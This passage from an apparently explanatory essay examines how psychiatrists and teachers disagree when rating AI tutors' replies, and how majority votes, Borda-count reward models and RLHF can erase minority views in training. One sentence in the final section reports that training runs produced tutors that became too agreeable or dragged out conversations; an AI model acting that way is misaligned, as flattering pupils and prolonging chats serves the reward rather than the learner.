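After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour. Psychiatrist A, who treats children and adolescents, first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient about most other faults. Psychiatrist B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the person would seek help, and counted a safe reply as a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Psychiatrist C, who treats both age groups and has a background in cultural psychiatry, stressed that a reply that suits one community could be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues call these outlooks safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed, and argue that all three are legitimate.

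The scores for boundaries fit this account best. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 96% of those that A gave a 4. C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and C applied this standard very consistently. A had a different standard and was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

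However, the rubric probably made this disagreement worse. A reply scores 2 if it has "no disclaimer" and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states its role and recommends professional care when needed. Many replies must have recommended care without stating a role, and the rubric has no obvious score for those. If the researchers had asked about the disclaimer and the referral separately, A and C might have agreed on nearly every answer. They would still have disagreed about whether the disclaimer matters, but a developer would know exactly what the dispute was about.

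Much of the disagreement was also about how strict to be, rather than which replies were better. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which is worse than chance, but the ICC was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists weakly agreed on the order of the replies. A preference comparison removes differences in strictness, because each rater compares two replies by their own standard. A developer using preference comparisons would need to know how closely the three rankings matched once strictness is set aside, which Jafari and colleagues don't report.

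The harm scores don't fit the researchers' explanation. Because C's harm scores were the highest, the researchers say C saw the replies as more harmful and less adequate than the other two psychiatrists did. But in the researchers' own rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. Unless C read the scale backwards, C considered the replies safer and less empathetic than the other two did. Those judgments are consistent, since a reply can be harmless without being much help.

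Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists can't represent the whole profession, that all three trained in the United States, and that single replies give raters less to go on than conversations. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves. Because only one psychiatrist held each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of a clinical philosophy from an individual's habits. The interviews came after the ratings, and people are good at finding principles behind choices they have already made. The study is strong evidence that qualified clinicians can differ consistently after practising together, but weaker evidence that three schools of thought cause the difference or that better questions wouldn't narrow it.

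Teachers' ratings can be unreliable too, but the psychiatrists' overall alpha of 0.147 was less than half the figure for the educators who rated Google's first LearnLM tutor.

### Larger groups of clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of a much larger group, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies (demonstrations), and others rated replies or advised on the company's approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

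The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair, but the percentages are hard to interpret because it doesn't report what share of replies the clinicians rejected. If each clinician rejected half of them, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected a fifth, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

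The company also wrote the guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe ideal and undesired behaviour, and outside experts reviewed them. The clinicians could object, but they were working from guides that already existed. This may have helped them agree, as a shared rubric helps teachers agree.

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) collected far more ratings, 70,000 in total. Three experts with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 messages, most of them from real counselling. Each message had ten replies, one written by a person and nine by language models, and the experts scored every reply on seven qualities, such as empathy and safety.

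The experts spent five to ten minutes on each message and its ten replies. At 70 ratings per message, that is four to nine seconds per rating, including reading time. The total of 80 to 170 hours is about enough for one pass through the messages, so the three experts probably divided the work instead of all rating the same replies. If so, nobody could measure how much they agreed, and Badawi and colleagues report no such figure.

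Their ICCs measure how well four language-model judges agreed with the experts. The judges ranked the nine models much as the experts did on guidance (0.85 to 0.95) but not on safety (0.26 to 0.69). Agreement on safety may look worse partly because the experts gave every model an average safety score of at least 4.46 out of 5, so the models differed little. The judges also scored empathy higher than the experts did, by as much as 0.8 points.

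It would be a mistake to line up these results and conclude that one group of clinicians was more reliable than another:

| Study | Who agreed with whom | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists with each other | Single replies, from 1 to 5 | ICC of 0.087 to 0.295 |
| OpenAI | Clinicians with each other | Replies, as desirable or undesirable | 71% to 77% agreement |
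| Badawi and colleagues | Four language models with the experts | Nine models' average scores | ICC of 0.26 to 0.95 |

The averaging in the last row matters most. A judge can be wrong about many individual replies and still rank nine models correctly, because its errors largely cancel out over 1,000 messages. They don't cancel out for a pupil, who gets only one reply at a time.

### When a pupil confides in a homework tutor

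Prothero (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Will Soon Have Parental Controls* that teenagers increasingly use chatbots for companionship and mental health as well as schoolwork. Governments have begun to set rules for these uses, and they differ on whether an AI homework tutor should deal with a pupil's feelings at all.

China encourages some emotional support by AI in schools. The Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) allows pupils to use generative AI for "a reasonable level of psychological adjustment" under the supervision of teachers and parents. A pupil may confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over learning, get comfort and suggestions for coping, or practise public speaking with a simulated audience. Schools may also use AI to analyse pupils' behaviour and generate warnings of a psychological crisis for teachers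 to act on. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own.

In October 2025 the ministry went further and encouraged local authorities to try AI "psychological assistants", according to China Policy's *MoE backs AI-powered 'psychological assistants'*. More than 4,900 schools already had a system from the technology company iFlytek that screens pupils and includes a companion that monitors their emotions. Schools are short of counsellors, which makes such tools appealing, but experts have warned about inaccurate emotion recognition, privacy and dependence on virtual companions.

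Stricter Chinese rules on human-like AI took effect in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a covered service must calm a user who shows extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. If it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rules exclude learning services that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, so an ordinary homework tutor seems to have none of these duties, even though a pupil may tell it things she hasn't told anyone else. A product like EduChat, which offers both tutoring and emotional support, is harder to classify.

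England's standards for AI products in schools apply directly to the homework tutor. In January 2026, the Department for Education added sections on mental health and on emotional and cognitive development. According to the summary in Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), products should detect signs of distress and direct pupils to human help, and developers should involve child mental health experts in the design. Products should also avoid describing themselves in ways that suggest they have a will of their own. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, reports that products should flag worrying behaviour to safeguarding leads, the staff responsible for child protection.

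Detecting distress is difficult because serious cases are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Pupils using a homework tutor may well differ, but suppose the rate were the same among 100,000 of them. Then 150 would be at risk. A detector that caught 90% of these pupils and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,130 alarms a week, of which only 135, or 12%, would be correct. A school might accept that if each alarm led to a quiet word from a teacher, but much less readily if each led to a phone call to a parent.

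The signs may also be spread over many messages. In a later update, OpenAI described signals of risk hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations. "I'm useless at this" means little after one wrong answer, but perhaps much more after three weeks of similar remarks. A clinician who rates single replies can't teach a model to notice that pattern.

A school tutor has an advantage over a general chatbot because there is usually a responsible adult who knows the pupil. Jafari and colleagues recommend passing the cases that divide experts most to a person, and a school can do that. Clinicians would then have to agree only on when the tutor should call for help, not on the best reply. OpenAI's agreement rates suggest that clinicians would still often disagree, even on a yes-or-no question.

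### A frustrated pupil

Suppose the pupil with the bracket mistake has now failed three times to solve 2(x + 3) = 14. She writes, "I'm so stupid. I hate this. Just tell me."

A teacher might keep her working but make the step smaller: "You were right to start with the bracket. What is 2 times 3?" She is one multiplication away from the right answer, and getting it may cheer her up more than sympathy would. If the tutor stops the lesson whenever she gets upset, she may also learn that she can avoid algebra by getting upset.

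A counsellor might leave the equation for a minute and say, "That sounds really frustrating. Is it just this question, or has it been a bad day?" The student may be too upset to take in another hint, and she has criticised herself as well as the exercise. If a tutor answers "I'm so stupid" with a multiplication question, she may feel that nobody is listening.

Each reply would lose marks on the other profession's rubric. The teacher's reply shows little active listening as Jafari and colleagues define it, since it neither reflects what the pupil wrote nor asks about it. The counsellor's reply fails the MRBench criterion of making the next step clear. A developer who trained one reward model on both sets of scores could end up with a tutor that opens every hint with "I understand how you feel", the kind of stock phrase that scores only a 2 on the psychiatrists' rubric.

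In practice, many teachers would acknowledge the frustration in a few words and then ask the smaller question, and many counsellors would be happy with that. They would differ more if she wrote the same thing every evening, because the teacher may think she needs easier exercises and the counsellor may think she needs to talk to someone. The clinicians might not agree among themselves either. Going by their interviews, psychiatrist A might approve the teacher's reply because it does no harm, B might ask whether she would come back tomorrow, and C might want the tutor to remind her that it is an AI and to find out who else she can turn to.

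England's standards only partly settle what the tutor should do. Under them, developers should avoid providing full solutions by default, which favours the smaller question, but should also look for distress, which favours the counsellor's question. A sensible tutor could ask the counsellor's question once, return to the equation if she says it's only the maths, and alert an adult if she doesn't. To train such a tutor, the developer would need teachers and counsellors to judge the same conversations, including what happened on earlier evenings, and a record of who made each judgement.

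## What happens to disagreement when the model is trained?

Few projects record who made each judgement. Most aggregate the raters' judgements into one label or score per item, then train or test on the result. After aggregation, a reply the teachers disagreed about can end up with the same label or score as one they all approved of. Training can then reduce any disagreement that remains.

### How projects settle disagreements

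Researchers often settle disagreements by majority vote. When Petukhova and colleagues asked ten people to compare tutors' replies, all ten judged the same 15 comparisons, and the majority decided each one. Only one person judged each of the other 90, so a unanimous verdict, a narrow majority and one person's opinion counted the same in the final percentages.

Other projects average the experts' ratings. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers rated machine-written feedback on programming exercises and gave its teaching quality an average of 3.84 out of 5. That average could come from teachers who nearly all gave a 4, or from a mixture of 5s and 2s. The researchers saw disagreement in the teachers' comments, so they also calculated a disagreement score, which few projects do.

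The way readers' ratings are combined can change which essays come out ahead. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers judged Korean essays by students and by language models. On creativity of expression, the students' essays received one more positive rating in total than those by Alibaba's Qwen2. But Qwen2 comes out ahead under majority vote, because most of the readers rated two of its essays positively and only one student's.

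Some teams have raters talk until they agree, or ask a third person to decide. Two of the researchers on *MAGIC* (2025), a system that gives feedback on essays, compared 12 pairs of feedback, and a third settled their disagreements. *EduFair-Bench* instead reported the labels its raters gave independently, so any remaining disagreement was visible.

A project can also look for different raters. *PATS* first recruited educators through Prolific to compare 200 conversations, but their agreement had a kappa below 0.2, and the team then hired its four experienced teachers. Or a project can drop the disputed items, which improves the agreement figure, but the model then learns only from the easy cases.

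### How a 60% majority becomes a 98% tutor

Suppose a developer does none of this and keeps every comparison. A hundred teachers consider the bracket mistake, and 60 prefer a hint while 40 prefer an explanation. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss fits these choices best when the hint's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The usual RLHF objective then gives

trained odds of a hint = starting odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

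where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. If the starting model gave hints and explanations equally often, the trained tutor gives the hint 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum. The result depends heavily on β and on the starting model:

| β | Hints, if the starting model gives them 50% of the time | Hints, if the starting model gives them 10% of the time |
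|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The second column of percentages is probably more realistic, since untrained models usually give the solution. In that column, the majority's preference prevails only when β is below about 0.18. If β falls slightly further, the minority's preference almost disappears, so only a narrow range of β produces a tutor that reflects how teachers are divided.

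Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the trained model reproduces the split in the reward model only if β is 1 and the starting model gives the replies equal probability. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, training removes the minority preference completely. When they sampled pairs of replies from two small models, the starting model often gave one reply in the pair nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1.

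Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a reward for variety, to make the model's replies match the split in people's preferences. With β at 1, this reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Both models are old, and the data were general chat. In one setting they tested, the method also made replies about twice as long.

Matching the teachers' split isn't obviously better teaching, though. The tutor would randomly give six pupils in ten a hint and the other four an explanation, and no teacher asked for that. If the two groups of teachers imagined different pupils, the tutor should find out which kind of pupil it is teaching.

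### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context". It is anything that affects people's judgements but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, which pupil they had in mind or which goal they cared about most.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the American government gives to low-income students. Training on users' feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose the information inconveniences each of 80 richer students by one unit and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 20 units. Mentioning the grants has a net benefit of 320 units, but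 80 of the 100 students prefer the answer that leaves them out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer.

They also prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule based on points. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can score each reply independently.

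For example, 100 teachers might rank three replies to the bracket mistake as follows:

| Reply | 55 teachers | 45 teachers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "What does the 2 multiply?" | 1st | 3rd | 110 |
| B: "2(x + 3) is 2x + 6. Can you finish it?" | 2nd | 1st | 145 |
| C: the full solution | 3rd | 2nd | 45 |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it would win a head-to-head vote against either. But B wins the Borda count, and its best-fitting reward is about 0.53 higher than A's. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tutor gives B more than 99% of the time.

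B's win may be a good result, since no teacher ranks B last, while 45 rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours widely acceptable replies, and that critics object that it can favour bland ones for the same reason. The bigger problem is that B's win depends on things that have little to do with whether B is better than A.

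Including C in the comparisons puts B ahead of A, even though no teacher ranks C first. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. A developer who generates replies with a model that tends to give solutions will have many versions of C, and each one adds to B's lead. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone still has to define when two replies are near-duplicates.

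Cleaning the data by taking a majority vote on each pair of replies before training, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do, can also reverse the result. Training then ranks each reply by how many others the majority preferred it to. A ranks first because the majority preferred it to both of the others.

Raters can exploit the Borda count too. If the 55 teachers pretend to prefer C, the full solution, to B, the points become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, so A, the tutor they wanted, wins. A hundred teachers working separately are unlikely to do this, but a company or campaign group that supplies a lot of feedback might.

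### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no perfect rule exists for combining rankings. Suppose there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. No rule can always produce a consistent collective ranking and also meet these conditions:

- if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B
- the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B
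- no single person's ranking always prevails

The Borda count breaks the condition about A and B because removing C reverses their order. Any other rule for combining teachers' rankings will also have some defect of this kind, so a developer has to choose which one to accept.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and correctly concludes that a rule meeting the other conditions must give one person all the authority. But a developer can relax one of those conditions instead, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a large literature on doing so. The theorem also doesn't explain the 98% tutor. That example has only two replies, so a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions. The minority view disappears because of how training works.

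Arrow's problem may also be less common in teaching than in politics. If replies can be ordered by how much help they give, and each teacher likes a reply less the further that help is from the amount they prefer, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s. The rankings in the example fit this pattern, but they would not if some teachers preferred both extremes to the compromise.

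Random choice is another way around the theorem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a rule that picks a reply if a majority prefers it to each of the others, and chooses among replies at random if the majority's preferences go in a circle. Its experiments suggest that models trained this way follow the majority better than models trained with RLHF. But the rule doesn't help minorities, since it would always choose A in the example and the hint in the 60/40 case.

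Training also differs from an election, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses how this affects what carries over from voting theory. Voters choose from a short list, but a language model can write any number of replies, and each rater sees only a few of them. The reward model has to predict how people would judge the rest, and its predictions can be wrong even when people agree. All 100 teachers prefer B to C, so any sensible voting rule would rank B above C. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built on a limited set of features can still rank C above B.

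### Predicting the spread of opinion

Researchers have several ways of preserving disagreement during training, but have tested them mainly on offensive comments, irony and general chat. They don't seem to have tested any on teachers' disagreements about tutoring.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people would disagree about the reply. They tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, but they did not give the model this information. When they trained on each kind of judgment separately, differences between replies explained 89% and 77% of the variation in predicted scores. This fell to 53% when they mixed the two, so the method had detected that the raters were judging different things.

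A developer can then score each reply by the bottom of its range. In a test with prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time with this method, down from 25%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A tutor trained this way would avoid replies that some teachers strongly dislike, so it would probably also choose B.

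Predicting how people will split is harder. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict these splits for four kinds of text. On irony, which 506 people had labelled, the best system's prediction of the share who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the most common split. Systems did much better on two small datasets labelled by the same four people, but there they could also read the raters' written explanations.

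A system can also predict correctly how much annotators disagree but be wrong about which side has the majority. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that predicting 80% of annotators will choose a label when only 20% do gives exactly the right variance, so researchers need to check both the variance and the majority.

The main difficulty is that measuring disagreement takes many raters. If ten teachers judge a reply on which the profession splits 60/40, the split among those ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. A model can also learn from similar replies, but a project with only one or two raters per item records little disagreement for it to learn from.

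### Modelling each rater

A developer might also want to know who disagrees. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, which for a tutoring model might have six primary teachers, three secondary maths teachers and three specialists in dyslexia. The system repeatedly draws people who fit these descriptions from the dataset, predicts their votes, and reports a typical verdict and who dissented.

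Gordon and colleagues tested the method on offensive comments. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and those juries changed 14% of the decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every juror.

This makes explicit a choice that majority vote hides, but the votes are still predictions. A developer can put three dyslexia specialists on every jury without asking any of them about the reply. The predictions can be poor. In the irony part of the 2025 competition, the best system got individual raters' labels wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. It was the only system that did significantly better than that guess. Every rater in the test was also in the training data, so the competition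 didn't show whether a system could predict the labels of a teacher who wasn't.

The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while their age, gender and other characteristics made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful. The first result suggests collecting enough labels from each teacher to learn their habits, instead of relying on their job title. Doing so would mean storing an identifiable record of each teacher's opinions, which some may not want.

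### Training several reward functions

A developer can train a few reward models for different groups of raters instead of modelling every rater. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that separate reward models matched each group's preferences better than a shared one. The paper describes this work as preliminary. It measured only how well the models predicted known preferences, and left open whether the improvement is worth the extra computing.

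*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to give the same labels, then takes a majority vote within each group, so the developer needn't define the groups in advance. With teachers, this might show that those who explain early have little else in common.

Without using groups, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions so that the share of functions that score a reply higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the 60/40 split, six out of ten functions would score the hint higher. A single function that always scores the hint higher has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, on this question, while the set of ten has none. In tests, such sets had a lower error than the best possible single function of this kind.

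Each reward function produces a separate tutor, so a pupil could have one that teaches consistently instead of switching at random. But someone still has to decide which pupil gets which tutor, and the developer has to train and check them all.

A small group of teachers may not supply enough comparisons to train its own reward model. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same problem for languages with little preference data. The researchers trained a model on other languages so that it would adapt quickly to a new one. With only 100 comparisons in the new language, this improved the model's win rate by up to 33.4% over the usual methods. If the method worked as well for groups of teachers, dyslexia specialists could adapt a tutor in about eight hours, assuming five minutes per comparison. At the $80 an hour that the *PATS*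 teachers earned, that would cost less than $700.

The closest work on tutoring keeps different teaching goals separate, rather than different people's judgments. Chang and colleagues scored eight teaching goals separately before combining them, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a series of tutors with different penalties for bad teaching. A school could in principle choose a tutor from such a series. But teachers didn't supply the rewards, so the series shows which trade-offs are possible, not which ones teachers want.

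### Protecting the worst-served group

A group with its own reward model can still lose out if the developer wants a single tutor for everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training that tutor to maximise the reward of the group it serves worst. If one group of teachers gives the hint a reward of 1 and the explanation 0, and another group does the reverse, the best tutor by this measure uses each half the time. *MPO* (2025) shows that this objective is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards under the least favourable weights.

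A group's influence doesn't depend on its size, so a group with 5% of the teachers has as much influence as one with 95%. This protects teachers of disabled pupils, but it gives the same protection to a few teachers with a bad idea. The developer also has to decide what counts as a group, and dividing teachers differently can change which group is worst off.

Comparing rewards between groups is also a problem, because the Bradley–Terry model produces larger reward differences for people who choose more consistently. Teachers who had practised with the rubric might therefore seem to care more about every reply than teachers who hadn't.

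Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried something slightly similar in tutoring. In a strict version of their reward, a rejection by any model judge cancelled all credit for the pupil's success. This gave every judge a veto, but the judges applied the researchers' own criteria, so the veto didn't protect any group of teachers.

### Asking the user when views split

A tutor that could predict disagreement might ask the pupil which kind of help they want, such as a hint or a worked example for the bracket mistake. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a longer version, in which a language model talks with each user to help them work out what they want, then uses their answers to score replies. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's preferences from a few comparisons. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment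 from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) does the same without needing training data that records which rater made each choice.

Current reward models are not very good at judging replies by an individual user's preferences. The best one tested in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) was right 75.9% of the time.

Pupils may also ask for something that doesn't help them learn. A tired twelve-year-old will often choose the solution. It would be more useful to ask her what she knows, with a question such as "Has anyone shown you how to multiply out a bracket?" Her answer could settle the matter if the teachers disagreed only because they imagined different pupils. If they had different aims, her answer wouldn't help, and the person to ask is probably her teacher.

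Asking each teacher for more than one comparison would also help. A 50/50 split could mean that nobody cares much or that two camps feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison from each person can't distinguish these cases, but two can, under certain assumptions. Many projects already collect several comparisons from each teacher and only need to record which ones came from the same person.

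### When the minority is mistaken

All these methods risk preserving errors. If 3 teachers out of 100 accept the wrong answer x = 5.5, a tutor doesn't need to represent their view. Some disagreement barely reflects people's views. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which crowdworkers checking whether texts were factually consistent agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.07). Majority vote is a good way to remove that kind of noise.

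This is a strong objection to treating every label as a legitimate view, but a weaker one to keeping the labels. A developer can check the mathematics separately and keep the experts' disagreement only on questions such as when to explain. The majority can also be mistaken, and a developer who keeps only its labels can't use the dataset to discover this when evidence about pupils' learning arrives later. Sometimes the minority knows more, like the poorer students in the Pell Grant example, who were right about what they needed.

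The pattern of disagreement offers some evidence about its cause. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 68% of the posts in the offensive category, compared with 36% of the normal ones. If the disagreements were just misclicks, they should be spread more evenly. The researchers think raters draw the line between hateful and offensive in different places. That is plausible, but the pattern can't prove it, because careful people also make more mistakes on borderline cases.

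Asking raters to look again is more direct. For one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation was valid, including their own. A label is probably a mistake if the person who chose it later rejects their own explanation, and probably a legitimate alternative if the others accept the explanation despite having chosen a different label. Teachers could do the same with tutors' replies. The second round took 7,732 judgements for 1,933 explanations, so a developer with a limited budget might use it only for the replies that teachers disagreed on the first time.

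## What can go wrong when a small group's preferences shape the model?

A developer can collect teachers' judgements carefully, record their disagreements, and still end up with a tutor that suits only those teachers. Researchers have observed some of the possible harms in training runs, where tutors became too agreeable, dragged out conversations or got worse at mathematics. Other harms are still inferences, since nobody seems to have shown that a tutor picked up a false belief from the teachers who trained it, or taught badly in one country because its raters came from another.

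### How few examples it takes

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023, *LIMA*) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or a reward model. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a deliberately uniform style that often acknowledged the question before answering it. When people compared models' answers to 300 prompts, they rated LIMA's as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They rated LIMA's as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

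Improving the model's conversation took even fewer examples. When the team added 30 dialogues, ten of which they had written, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45% to 76%. Failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that supporters have used the term for different claims. It also cites critics who found that on many tasks a model needs a lot of fine-tuning before it stops improving. A thousand examples may therefore be enough to teach style but not a difficult skill.

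*TeachLM* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on real tutoring sessions. Ordinary chatbots often put three or four questions into one message, which few human tutors would do. Fine-tuning moved the models closer to human tutors on all six measures, but simple conversational habits changed sooner than more complex teaching behaviours.

One teacher writing 20 demonstrations a day would finish 1,000 in ten school weeks. That teacher could probably determine how warm a tutor sounds and how often it asks questions, but would find it harder to teach it when a question will help. The evidence for this kind of influence is strong, although LIMA used its 1,000 examples to train a general chatbot, and nobody has repeated the experiment with rival groups of teachers. Needing so few examples also makes one group's habits easy to correct, since another group can write a thousand of its own.

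### Mistakes that most teachers share

Checking whether raters agree can't reveal an error that nearly all of them make. The best-documented candidate for such an error is the belief that pupils learn better when teaching matches their preferred learning style, such as visual, auditory or kinaesthetic (through movement).

In *Neuromyths in Education*, a 2012 survey of 242 teachers by Sanne Dekker and colleagues, 93% of the British teachers and 96% of the Dutch teachers agreed with this claim. A Spanish survey, also called *Neuromyths in Education*, found 91.1% agreement, and *Educational neuromyths in higher education* found 90.7% among university staff in Ecuador. These samples may not represent each country's teachers, but the belief is clearly widespread. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* cites a review of 37 samples in which the lowest figure was 58%.

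Thinking about special needs doesn't seem to stop teachers from believing in learning styles. *Unveiling teachers’ beliefs on visual cognition and learning styles* asked 133 Portuguese and Swedish teachers about deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils. Among the Portuguese teachers who thought these pupils had better visual skills than hearing pupils, 90% believed in learning styles, compared with 60% of the other Portuguese teachers. Among the Swedish teachers, it was nearly 90% in both groups.

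To show that matching lessons to learning styles works, researchers have to give visual and auditory learners both kinds of lesson and find that each group learns more from its own kind. In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed the research and found very few studies with this design, several of which contradicted the claim. A 2024 meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger found a modest average benefit from matching, but only about a quarter of the outcome measures showed the required pattern. They judged the benefit too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

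*Why educators endorse a neuromyth* suggests that the belief in learning styles grew out of the fact that people have preferences about how they receive information. It is easy to assume that the way someone prefers is also the most effective.

Suppose a tutor replies to the bracket mistake with "You're a visual learner, so let's draw it." If 90% of teachers believe in learning styles, a panel of three chosen at random has a 73% chance of consisting entirely of believers and a 97% chance of having a majority of them. A much larger panel would be even more likely to have that majority. Under a criterion such as "adapts to the learner", the believers might all give the reply a high score, consistently enough to produce an excellent kappa.

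A drawing might well help this pupil, but the tutor would do harm if it then withheld drawings from a classmate it had labelled an auditory learner. This is still an inference, because the surveys measure whether teachers agree with a statement, not how they score replies. A tutor could also have learned the learning-styles myth in pre-training, since plenty of text about education repeats it.

### One country's exam as a worldwide standard

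Chile's education ministry tests its teachers every year on their subjects and on pedagogy. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) uses exams from 2017 to 2023 to build the Pedagogy Benchmark, which has 920 general multiple-choice questions and 223 on special needs. Of the 97 models tested, the best at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 89% of the general questions right. The team publishes the rankings online to help developers choose models for educational products. One ministry's answers have therefore become a standard for judging AI tutors in other countries.

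The team reduced 9,978 questions to 1,143. GPT-4o-mini translated them into English, and a single expert in pedagogy edited them and removed any that were specific to Chile. The team then ran 36 models and found about a tenth of the questions that most models consistently got wrong. It inspected these questions, found faults such as ambiguous wording or several correct answers, and removed the questions. This was sensible, but the team was more likely to scrutinize a question if the ministry's answer differed from the models'. It may therefore have removed some distinctively Chilean views of teaching along with the faulty questions.

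One of the special-needs questions describes Rodrigo, a restless preschool pupil who leaves tasks unfinished and hides his classmates' things. The correct answer is to focus support on the cognitive area, rather than the social, emotional or health areas. A specialist elsewhere might want to know why he hides things before choosing an area. Models' scores on the special-needs and general questions correlated at 0.94, but the stronger models tended to do slightly worse on the special-needs questions.

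Lelièvre and colleagues acknowledge that "pedagogy is not universal". They looked for similar exams from other countries, but the licences of those they found ruled out a public dataset. They also estimate that Chilean teachers would score about 50%, but they based this on average marks for whole exam papers, so it is weak evidence of whether teachers accept the ministry's view of pedagogy. The benchmark tests models rather than training them, so it would spread Chilean norms only if developers chose or tuned models to do well on it, which is plausible but not documented.

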